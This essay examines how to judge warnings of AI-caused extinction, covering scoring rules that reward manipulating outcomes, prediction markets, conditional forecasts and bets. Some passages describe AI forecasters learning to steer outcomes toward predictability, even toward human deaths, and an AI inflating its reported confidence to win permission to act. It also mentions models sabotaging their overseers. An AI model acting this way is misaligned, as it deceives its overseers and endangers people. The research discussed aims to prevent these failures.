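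The usual reply is that the people giving these warnings are asking for restrictions on their own industry, which they would be unlikely to do if they were just trying to sell a product. How convincing this is depends on the restriction. Large companies can benefit from safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so a chief executive who asks for audits has proved little. Amodei's request goes somewhat further against his company's interests, because he also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, as Mowshowitz notes with approval.

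It is much harder to explain the employees' support for the Sanders–Casar bill as marketing. They asked Congress to permanently ban what their employers are racing to build, and to send some violators to prison. Employees who publicly support restrictions may also risk their jobs. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that one of them said he believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

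So the marketing theory may well explain part of what the companies say, while explaining little of what Coxon or the bill's supporters did.

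## What scoring rules reward when a forecast changes the outcome

Some forecasters who want a halt also want a good record for accuracy. A scoring rule measures accuracy by turning an announced probability and an outcome into a number. The best-known rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of a 70% chance of rain does better if it rains, scoring 0.09, than if it stays dry, scoring 0.49.

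The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score they can expect by announcing what they believe. If the true probability is q and the forecaster announces r, the expected score is:

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only (r − q)², which is smallest when r = q.

The other term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and falls to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. This term is harmless when the forecast has no effect on q. But if the forecast can change q, the forecaster can also improve the score by making the event more predictable, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) explain in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

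### When the accurate forecast doesn't score best

In the running example, announcing a risk of r leaves an actual risk of 0.9 − 0.4r, and the only forecast that is still correct after publication is 0.643. Putting 0.9 − 0.4r in place of q gives an expected Brier score of:

0.9 − 2.2r + 1.8r²

This is lowest when r is 2.2/3.6, or about 0.611. Announcing 0.611 leaves an actual risk of about 0.656, so a forecaster who wants the best score understates the risk by 4.4 percentage points. The understatement makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it also makes a halt less likely, which pushes the risk further above 50% and makes extinction easier to predict.

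The same rule rewards exaggeration when the danger is smaller. Suppose the risk without a halt is 0.3 instead of 0.9, and nothing else changes. Announcing a risk of r then leaves an actual risk of 0.3 − 0.1r, and the best-scoring report is about 0.292, which leaves an actual risk of 0.271. Below 50%, lowering the risk makes the outcome more predictable, so the forecaster gains by slightly overstating the risk to make governments more likely to halt.

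One formula covers both cases. At the report with the best expected Brier score (unless that report is 0 or 1):

announced risk − actual risk = slope of the response function × (announced risk − 0.5)

The slope is how much the actual risk changes for each percentage point added to the announced risk, here −0.4 and −0.1. The gap is zero only if the forecast has no effect at that point or the announced risk is exactly 50%.

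A forecaster in the first case might have any of four aims.

| Forecaster's aim | Announced risk | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be correct after publication | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
| Get the best expected score | 0.611 | 0.656 | 0.228 |
| Get the best score if humanity survives | 0 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| Make extinction as unlikely as possible | 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

Lowering the announced forecast from 0.643 to 0.611 improves the expected score by less than 0.002, but it adds about 100 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. I doubt any human researcher would be tempted to do this for a better score. Somebody who wants a halt has a much stronger reason to announce a probability of 1 than to lower an honest forecast by three percentage points.

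The problem is more serious for AI systems trained to predict accurately. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes several ways such a system could learn to steer outcomes without anyone intending it, for example if developers repeatedly keep whichever models score best. Hudson writes that because "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one", such a system could, in the worst case, threaten human survival.

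### How large the error can be

The problem is not peculiar to the Brier score. A rule is *strictly* proper if, without influence, honesty is the only way to get the best expected score. For every such rule, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that there are response functions with exactly one correct forecast where some other forecast scores better. They also showed that if somebody picks a smooth response function at random, under mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. (Two of the four researchers, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, did most of their work on this under the mentorship of Evan Hubinger.)

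They also put a limit on the error. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score, the gap between the announced and the actual risk is at most the steepest slope multiplied by the announced risk's distance from 50%. A slope of 0.4 allows an error of at most 20 percentage points. One researcher's influence on the chance of extinction is presumably far smaller. If each percentage point Hubinger added to his figure changed the actual risk by a hundredth of a point, the best-scoring report would be off by at most half a point.

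The errors can be substantial when a forecast has more influence on the outcome. The same team simulated questions with five possible outcomes and linear response functions. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. But the team drew the response functions at random instead of estimating them from how people respond to forecasts.

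Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found a similar failure under two patterns. In "drift", the probability moves towards the forecast, as when a prediction of high inflation makes people buy early, which raises prices. In "reversion", a forecast near 0 or 1 moves the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. Under both patterns, no strictly proper rule makes it best to announce the original probability, unless that probability is 0, 50% or 100%. For example, if the original probability is 70% and drift moves it a fifth of the way towards the forecast, the best report under the Brier score is about 77%.

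Chan's solution is to pay forecasters a flat fee, so that they gain nothing by steering the outcome, and to fine them if an audit finds that they misreported. But the auditor needs a way to tell what the true probability was, and nobody has one for extinction. The auditor could compare an AI researcher's public figure with private messages, but this could punish an accurate forecaster, because Chan counts any departure from the probability before publication as a misreport. In the running example that probability is 0.9, so the auditor would fine a forecaster for announcing 0.643, the only accurate public forecast.

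### Attempts to repair the rules

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer who knows the steepest possible slope can choose a different scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. But such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly. To keep the forecaster in the running example within one percentage point of the truth, their type of rule would have to penalize a small error near 67% about 800 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. They point out that nobody could sensibly offer an expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one part of the range and a few cents in another, and they prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar defect.

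Even this repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. When the forecast has only a small influence on the outcome, the worst-case error under any proper scoring rule is at least roughly proportional to that influence. An AI forecast that distinguishes between extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither already has three outcomes.

An honest forecaster may also have several correct forecasts to choose from. In the earlier case where governments stop only if they expect others to stop, forecasts of 0.9 (no halt) and 0.1 (a halt) were both correct. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the rule scores a 90% chance of extinction the same as a 10% chance. If a halt left a 20% risk instead of 10%, the forecaster would get a better score by announcing 0.9 and letting the race continue.

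Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, worries that an AI system with this freedom could learn to pick the future it prefers. Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities under a rule that leaves it no choice. It must report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of the set and acted on that part.

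In the example, if governments keep racing when they hear no forecast, the smallest set contains only 0.9. The basic version would give only the forecast of disaster and leave out the way to avoid it. Heitzig also describes a variant that includes every number that would be correct if forecast on its own, so it would include 0.1 as well. That seems much more useful to a government, but Heitzig acknowledges that it is hard to reward honest reporting of sets with a proper scoring rule.

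Conditional forecasts of the risk with and without a halt avoid some of these difficulties, provided that the forecast affects extinction only by making a halt more or less likely. But a scorer can check only the forecast whose condition comes true, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by lying about the other one. Suppose the risk is 0.9 without a halt and 0.3 with one, and the government will choose whichever option the forecaster says is safer. If the forecaster is honest, a halt follows and the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. If the forecaster falsely claims that a halt would raise the risk to 0.95, the government lets development continue. The scorer then never checks the false forecast, and the honest forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.09.

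Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot remove this sort of incentive in general, even when the conditional probabilities themselves don't depend on the forecast. They offer two ways around the result:

- **Pay for good results.** The forecaster's pay depends mainly on how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a bonus for accuracy too small to make a worse decision worth causing. In the example, the forecaster would lose by blocking the halt. But the payment has to reflect everything the government cares about, including the cost of a halt, and the government has to follow the forecasts.
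- **Subtract the unpredictability.** The scorer estimates how unpredictable the event was and removes that from the score, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the event easier to predict. This requires at least two observed outcomes under each condition, so it cannot work for human extinction.

Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete by scoring them against one another, so that a more predictable world gives none of them an advantage. The government also acts on the most favorable forecast it receives for each option. If one forecaster claims that a halt would leave a 95% risk and another honestly says 30%, the government goes ahead with the halt, and the liar can then expect a much worse score than the honest forecaster. Hudson's main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is far from the case for AI risk, where experts disagree widely.

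Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that lead to fixed points without a special scoring rule. These methods repeatedly adjust a forecast to fit the outcomes of the previous one, treating those outcomes as given, so the system gets no credit for influencing them. If people don't respond too strongly to the forecasts, this leads to an accurate forecast. But the incentive to manipulate outcomes can return if developers try many training methods and keep the one with the best total score.

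Spreading influence among many forecasters also helps. If 100 people contributed equally to the public forecast in the running example, each would score best by reporting about 64.2%, which is within a tenth of a percentage point of the actual risk. The problem is therefore smaller for a large tournament than for a single famous forecaster or a widely used AI system.

### Forecasters who want more than a good score

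All of these repairs except paying for good results assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. People giving AI warnings usually care much more about what governments do. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study a similar conflict in AI oversight in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. In their setup, a system reports how confident it is that an action will succeed, and it may act if the figure is high enough. The system gains from both accuracy and permission to act, so it inflates its report. They show that the overseer can often correct for this by requiring a higher figure.

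Suppose a government wants to halt AI development only if the risk is at least 20%, and a forecaster would accept a Brier score up to 0.09 worse to get a halt. If the government acts only on announcements of 50% or more, a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% has to exaggerate by 30 points. This worsens the expected score by exactly 0.09, which is just acceptable. A forecaster who believes the risk is 15% has to exaggerate by 35 points, which worsens the expected score by about 0.12, more than the forecaster would accept. The government would therefore halt in exactly the cases it wanted to.

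This result is neat but would be hard to use here. The government would need to know how badly each forecaster wants a halt, which varies. Lovén and Tarkoma's model also assumes that the decision doesn't change the probability of the event, but a halt is meant to change that probability. Members of the public who didn't know about the higher bar would take the 50% literally.

### Tournaments and markets on extinction

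Extinction creates a problem for scoring even if forecasts have no influence on it. If the score counts only when somebody is alive to calculate it, the Brier score for a reported probability r is always r², so the best report is zero whatever the forecaster believes. For this reason, a commenter on the forecasting site Metaculus recommended giving extinction by 2100 the lowest possible probability. The commenter called the remark "pseudo humorous", but *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, which quotes it, suggests that some forecasters take such advice seriously.

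A forecaster's influence on the outcome can complicate this incentive. Suppose a site awards survivors 1 − r² points for a reported extinction probability of r, and the forecaster counts dying as zero points. The best report in the running example is then 0.5, because a higher report improves the forecaster's chance of surviving to receive points.

Low forecasts on such sites are therefore hard to interpret. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do what people can.) In October 2025, the forecast from 142 people was 2%. They may have thought extinction was that unlikely, but the scoring gave them no reason to forecast anything higher.

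*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to score forecasts of existential risk without waiting for the outcome. In "reciprocal scoring", organizers randomly assign forecasters with good records to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can get their scores within days. If they can't communicate, neither can influence the number it has to predict, so reciprocal scoring also removes the reward for making the world more predictable.

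Scoring teams on how well they predict each other's forecasts rewards predicting opinions. A team that believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 1% does best by saying 1%. Karger and colleagues argue that careful rules can make a thoughtful best guess the winning strategy, and they would trust the method only where it also does well on questions with known answers. That safeguard is sensible, but success on short-term questions can't rule out a mistake about superintelligence that all the best forecasters share.

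Betting markets have a purer form of the survival problem. Anyone who bets against extinction will either win or be dead, and a contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct is worthless to a selfish trader, who wouldn't be alive to collect. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that this is a large part of why the big exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi don't list such contracts. Manifold, where people bet with play money, does list them, but *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* complains that they "trade more like opinion polls". Betting against extinction is unattractive too, because a contract that costs 90 cents today and pays a dollar in 2040 earns less than 1% a year.

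The economist Robin Hanson has suggested letting people trade tickets to refuges. Their price would rise with the danger, because a ticket is valuable in a disaster. This could work for a nuclear war, but a refuge might not protect people from a superintelligence. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* objects more generally that people who bet on a catastrophe make money only if it happens. A trader whose large bet alarmed governments into preventing the catastrophe would lose the stake.

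Extinction can distort the prices of other contracts too. The LessWrong post shows that if extinction cancels a bet, a trader should price a contract on an event by the event's probability *given that humanity survives*. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 kills the trader and cancels the bet. The contract is then worth 60 cents instead of 50, because three of the five rolls that leave the trader alive win. The effect on short-term markets is small. The post estimates that it would have raised the price of a 2025 contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan from 9 cents to about 9.3.

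The price of a long-term contract on an AI halt could be far higher than the chance of a halt. In the running example, announcing a 0.643 chance of extinction gives a halt a 32% chance. People survive 90% of the time with a halt and 10% of the time without one, so if humanity survives, there is an 81% chance that a halt happened. A $1 contract that paid out only after the danger had passed would therefore be worth 81 cents, while one that paid as soon as governments agreed to a halt would be worth 32 cents. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), once people treat a market price as the best summary of informed opinion, the price begins to change what it measures. Officials who read 81 cents as the chance of a halt might think a halt was already likely and do less to secure one.

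## How to judge a warning when the catastrophe has not happened

Suppose humanity survives to the end of 2036. How much this counts against the people who warned of extinction depends mainly on whether AI development halted first.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking that two views of the danger are equally likely. On the high-danger view, the risk of extinction is 0.9 without a halt and 0.1 with one, as in the running example. On the low-danger view, it is 0.05 without a halt and 0.01 with one. Suppose also that companies build superintelligence unless a halt stops them, and that the probability of a halt is the same on both views.

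| What happened | Chance of survival if danger is high | Chance of survival if danger is low | Credence in high danger afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, no halt | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% |
| A halt | 0.9 | 0.99 | 48% |

The last column is the first chance of survival divided by the sum of the two. Surviving after building superintelligence would be strong evidence against the high-danger view, but surviving after a halt would provide almost no evidence about whether the halt was needed.

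Governments could easily misread that second result. If they lifted the halt because nothing had happened, the risk of extinction would be about 45%, barely below the initial 47.5%. The risk would fall further only if researchers had used the time well. The MIRI researcher who commented on *AI 2027* thinks they could use it well, because useful alignment work is now possible on existing models. He or she also expects humanity to be fairly safe if it reaches 2050 without handing the planet to AI.

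If there is neither a halt nor superintelligence, survival counts only against people who predicted that superintelligence would arrive by 2036.

Survival can be evidence even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Suppose you drink from one of two unlabeled bottles, one of which kills nine in ten drinkers while the other kills one in twenty. If you wake up the next morning, you should think you probably chose the safer bottle, even though you could never have observed your own death.

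The assumption that a halt is equally likely whether the danger is high or low is less secure, because governments may be more willing to stop if they have seen alarming things. Suppose the chance of a halt is 40% if the danger is high and 10% if it is low. The observer's credence in high danger should rise to 80% when the halt begins, then fall to 78% if everyone survives. The halt would be evidence of danger only if governments were responding to something other than the warnings. If they stopped just because the warnings frightened them, citing the halt as proof of the danger would be circular.

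### How a response changes the evidence

Kopec uses the likelihood ratio to explain why the same outcome can mean such different things. This ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

In his example, three voters, A, B and C, each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the voters never hear the prediction, X's probability of winning is 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, a ratio of 3. If the analyst announces the prediction and this makes B vote for X, the ratio falls to 2, so X's victory is weaker evidence for the hypothesis. Other reactions to the announcement could raise the ratio to 4,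 or lower it to 3/4, in which case X's victory would be evidence against the hypothesis. If the announcement guaranteed X's victory, the ratio would be 1 and the victory would not be evidence either way.

Kopec works mostly with self-fulfilling predictions, but the same thing happens with self-defeating ones. In the table, the hypothesis is that the danger is high and the observation is that everyone survives.

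| Response to the warning | Chance of survival if danger is high | Chance of survival if danger is low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Governments halt in either case | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Governments investigate, and impose a very effective halt only if the danger is high | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Companies race harder, which is riskier if the danger is high | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

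In the third case, survival is very slight evidence that the warning was right. In the last case, the warning backfired, so survival is even stronger evidence against high danger than it would be if nobody had listened.

Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, replies to Kopec that this is a technical problem, which economists can in principle remove with standard statistical methods. That is a reasonable answer for wheat prices, where economists can use many forecasts to estimate the effect of publishing one. A grader of extinction warnings can still take account of whether a halt happened, as the calculation above does, but has to supply the probabilities by judgment because there is only one planet and one outcome.

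### Scoring a forecast only if its condition held

The obvious way to grade the warning "if nobody imposes a halt, everyone will die" is to score it if there is no halt and cancel it if there is one. Some AI forecasters have started to make their forecasts conditional in this way. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts of AI milestones would from then on assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. They admitted that they had been unclear before. Their published materials implied that they had allowed for government intervention, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

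A condition like this protects a forecaster from blame if development halts, but a vague condition can excuse any missed forecast. Anthropic has already delayed training by six weeks, so one leading company isn't going as fast as it could. In November the same forecasters instead assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which leaves unclear whether six weeks is substantial. If their predicted milestones come late, they will have a motive to count the six-week delay as substantial.

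Even a precise condition can mislead people who want to know whether a halt would help. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Forecasters estimate how many people will die if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a requirement, because governments tend to require masks when an epidemic is already bad.

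Halts could produce the same illusion. Suppose governments impose a halt 95% of the time if the danger is high, because they see clear signs of it, and 1% of the time if the danger is low. If the two views are equally likely, a perfectly accurate forecaster would put the risk of extinction at 9.9% with a halt and 9.1% without one. The halt would therefore look slightly harmful, even though it cuts the risk by 80 percentage points when the danger is high and by 4 when it is low.

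Karger and colleagues' remedy is to ask forecasters what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then don't have to guess what events would have led to the policy. For AI, the question would be how likely extinction is if governments impose a halt tomorrow, whatever the evidence shows. In the example, the answers are 5.5% with a halt and 47.5% without one, which is what an official needs to know. But governments will almost certainly not impose a halt tomorrow, so forecasts on this more useful question can't be checked against an outcome.

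### Rerunning the forecast with what people did

Climate scientists can still evaluate a forecast when people emit more or less than it assumed. Warming depends on both physics and emissions, and RealClimate (2019) argues for judging a model's physics separately from its assumptions about emissions.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected warming with the temperatures that followed, and found 10 of the 17 consistent with observations. They then compared the warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, with the observed relationship. This is roughly like rerunning each model with the actual emissions, and 14 of the 17 were consistent.

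The best-known case is the middle scenario in a 1988 paper by James Hansen, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. The scenario's ratio of warming to forcing was consistent with observations, but its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing did, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons. Critics treated the overestimate as a failure of climate science, but some of it probably arose because governments had heeded someone else's warning about the ozone layer and agreed in 1987 to cut the main halocarbons.

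Besides excusing failed forecasts, the method exposes lucky ones. Several models from the 1970s got the temperature about right because two errors canceled out. They warmed too much for a given forcing, but they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The correction also didn't improve the models' average skill score, which was 0.69 on both tests. Scientists don't know the true forcing precisely, which may have made it easier for a model to count as consistent.

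For AI, the inputs would include computing power and the number of researchers. Kokotajlo's group now simulates the leading company's training runs in its forecasting model, partly to work out what would happen if a policy reduced the computing power available. If governments rationed computing power, someone could put the real amounts into the model and check whether it would have predicted AI's progress correctly.

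That would test how fast AI improves, but not whether superintelligence kills people. Climate scientists can measure warming at each level of forcing as it rises, while there is no partial extinction to measure. The method also worked badly for Hansen's low scenario, in which people drastically cut emissions and forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000. Hausfather and colleagues use that scenario to illustrate that their test is unreliable when a scenario's forcing differs dramatically from what happened. A halt would create the same problem, because any theory of AI risk predicts no deaths from superintelligence if it is never built.

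### Grading the predictions that come due sooner

A forecast of catastrophe usually includes claims about the years before it, which people can check whether or not the catastrophe comes. *AI 2027* is the best example because it gave so many numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the forecast's first nine months with what happened.

They found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, although the leading American companies were closer together than predicted.

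Later data changed the verdict. The two added a note that the pace looked more like 75%, and by August their estimate was 70–90%. Then METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated in November that these figures put AI's contribution to its own progress five months ahead of the scenario. This is one of many things they track, but it matters most to the story. The result surprised them, because three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to acceleration that large.

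These results are a serious problem for people who dismissed the scenario's speed as science fiction. They also count against Nathan Lambert's expectation that bottlenecks will hold back self-improvement, though AI could still run into those bottlenecks later. But they provide very little evidence about extinction, because someone who expects superintelligence to be friendly could have made the same predictions about revenue and coding. Only predictions about how AI systems behave would begin to test the forecast of extinction.

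The scenario did worse on politics. In its mid-2026 chapter, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede that this doesn't seem to have happened. They say their biggest miss was the public's attention to AI, although they suspect they chose a poor measure of it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2022–2026, in which the technical forecasts mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is a problem for an unconditional forecast of extinction, which depends heavily on what governments do, but it matters less for a forecast of what happens if they do nothing.

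Grading a scenario is also harder than grading a list of forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that choosing the likeliest event at every step would make a story too calm. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the safest prediction for any one month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once over the scenario's 33 months is 63%. So a realistic story has to include strange events that will probably not happen as described, and a fair grader needs to know in advance which parts the writers meant as forecasts.

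Forecasters also have reason to grade themselves generously. Several outsiders have graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. More usefully, it states beforehand what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can tell if the grader later changes the criteria.

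### Scoring against other forecasters

If no event can settle a question, graders can fall back on reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. If AI development were halted and humanity survived, graders could use this method to score estimates of how large the risk would have been without the halt, which survival alone would not show.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid deaths, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the truth, and a second for forecasts close to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. The rest knew that a random draw would decide their prizes. The median score on the main measure, where lower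 is better, was −0.53 for people rewarded for the truth, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for those whose prizes were random. On a fuller measure that included each person's uncertainty, people rewarded for the truth did slightly better than those rewarded for matching the panel.

People who tried to predict good forecasters' answers were nearly as accurate about events as people who tried to predict the events themselves. In a separate study, earlier in the pandemic, the researchers had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams' estimates converged, even though the government never adopted some of the policies.

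Forecasters can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all research the question and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without researching it. The researchers show that one participant who is known to work hard can be enough to rule out the lazy answers, provided everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. That condition is hard to meet for AI risk, because careful people reach very different numbers.

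The choice of panel matters even more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. If the panel were made up of superforecasters, a participant who knew this would have to copy their mistake to win. Organizers could instead choose people with good records on AI, but many of them work for AI companies or campaign about AI risk.

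Another weakness is that a forecaster who has information the other team lacks does better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, since if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Larger teams don't help with a company's confidential test results, which outsiders can't find.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

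Nobody can collect on a bet after the world ends, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid the pessimist in advance. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). *Another End-of-the-World Bet* quotes the central term, under which the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

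The bet is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. It works like a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he won't have to repay if everyone dies. Someone willing to borrow at that rate could accept the bet without expecting a catastrophe. If he could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation and cared only about money, accepting would make sense only if he put the risk above about 35%. Since the sum was only $100, he may also have accepted just to make a point.

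*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a later prepaid bet of €10,000, enough for a loss to hurt, on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn thought that human-level AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. His opponent put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. In the comments, Colbourn says that a smaller bet would not have had the same impact and that he had offered to go up to $250,000.

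Colbourn's opponent paid the €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt and which Colbourn supports. The money therefore went towards preventing the event that Colbourn was betting on. If PauseAI succeeds, Colbourn will lose the bet, but his loss won't show that the danger was small.

The main defect of these bets as a way to judge warnings is that Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200 even if a halt in 2028 keeps everyone alive, although survival after a halt is hardly evidence against him. The parties could fix this by agreeing that if a halt happens, the pessimist just returns the original stake. They could also bet on something that both sides would live to see. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by 2044, for better or worse. That bet would settle a disagreement about how powerful AI will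 become, but not about whether it will kill anyone. The AI Futures Project has also offered to bet with anyone who disagrees with a forecast in *AI 2027*.

### When a warning deserves credit

A sect leader could falsely predict that a flood will destroy the world in December, then claim in January that the members' prayers prevented it. AI researchers seem to have the same excuse if they can say "the warning worked" whenever no catastrophe happens.

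They do have it if they offer survival as their evidence. The calculation at the start of this section doesn't help them, because surviving a halt slightly *lowers* the credence in high danger. Anyone claiming credit needs other evidence, and the sect leader can't supply any.

The forecaster should have described beforehand how the warning was supposed to prevent the disaster, whereas the sect leader mentioned prayer only afterward. People can check a mechanism such as "Governments will ban the training of more capable models, so nobody will build superintelligence." If the forecaster predicted a treaty and the danger passed because a chip factory burned down, the warning didn't prevent the disaster.

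There should also be evidence that the warning led to the response, such as officials' records from before the decision or votes that changed after people heard the argument. The warnings of September 2026 plausibly had some influence on Congress, where Democrats cited alarms from inside the companies. The case that they influenced Anthropic's slowdown is weaker, because Dario Amodei gave other reasons for it.

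The hardest thing to show is that the danger would have been real without the response. After a halt, researchers could still study the most capable models that existed when it began. They might find that the safety methods companies had planned to use on the next generation were already failing, or that they worked well. Neither result would prove what a superintelligence would have done, but either could change the 48% figure a lot.

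This last part matters so much because credit depends on how much the warning raised the chance of a halt, multiplied by how much a halt lowered the risk. Suppose the warnings raised the chance of a halt from 20% to 30%. If the danger was high and a halt lowered the risk of extinction by 80 percentage points, the warnings cut that risk by 8 points, which is 640 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. If the danger was low and a halt lowered the risk by 4 points, the warnings cut it by 0.4 points. That is still 32 million expected deaths, which would have to be weighed against any harm a halt did by delaying medicines and reducing income.

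Some people make the opposite mistake and treat a prevented disaster as proof that there was never any danger, as Hansen's critics came close to doing. Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster doesn't happen, since their warnings may have prevented it. Such mockery is also risky, because it encourages governments to dismantle whatever is keeping people safe. The mockers would also need evidence that the risk was low without the halt, and survival doesn't show whether it was low or high.

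### What repeated alarms cost

People may stop listening even to a forecaster who deserves credit. The running example, in which the response strength was 0.5 and the accurate public forecast 0.643, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If each alarm with no visible disaster makes people a fifth less responsive, three of them reduce the strength to about 0.26. The accurate forecast, and with it the actual risk, then rises to about 0.75. In a population of 8 billion, that increase adds more than 800 million expected deaths.

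Listeners can judge warnings somewhat better by paying attention to the probability the forecaster gave. If a forecaster gives ten independent disasters a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens, so ten quiet outcomes are little evidence against the forecaster. Forty quiet outcomes would be strong evidence, because the chance of that is only 1.5%. A forecaster who gave each disaster a 90% chance would be discredited after the first few failed to happen, unless people had clearly acted on the warnings.

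A forecaster can lose credibility unnecessarily by leaving out a caveat. *AI 2027* had been out for seven months when its authors added a note, in November 2025, that their median forecasts were later than the year in the title. A reader who remembers only the title will still think the forecast failed if human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2028.

### A form for publishing a warning

A forecaster could prevent most of these disputes by filling in a short form before anything happens. The figures here are invented.

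| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI kills every human being |
| Date | before January 1, 2037 |
| Condition | no halt before that date; a halt means that the United States and China both ban the training of more capable models and let inspectors check; companies' voluntary delays don't count |
| Credence without a halt | 30%, whatever the reason that governments don't act |
| Credence with a halt | 5%, if governments impose one in 2027 and keep it in force, whatever the evidence then shows |
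| Chance of such a halt | 20%, with the effect of this warning included |
| Unconditional credence | 25% |
| Indicator | by the end of 2028, outside testers find a leading model sabotaging its overseers after training meant to stop it (50% likely) |
| Effect of the indicator | credence without a halt rises to 45% if they find this, and falls to 15% if they look properly and don't |
| Grader | a named person outside the forecaster's organization |

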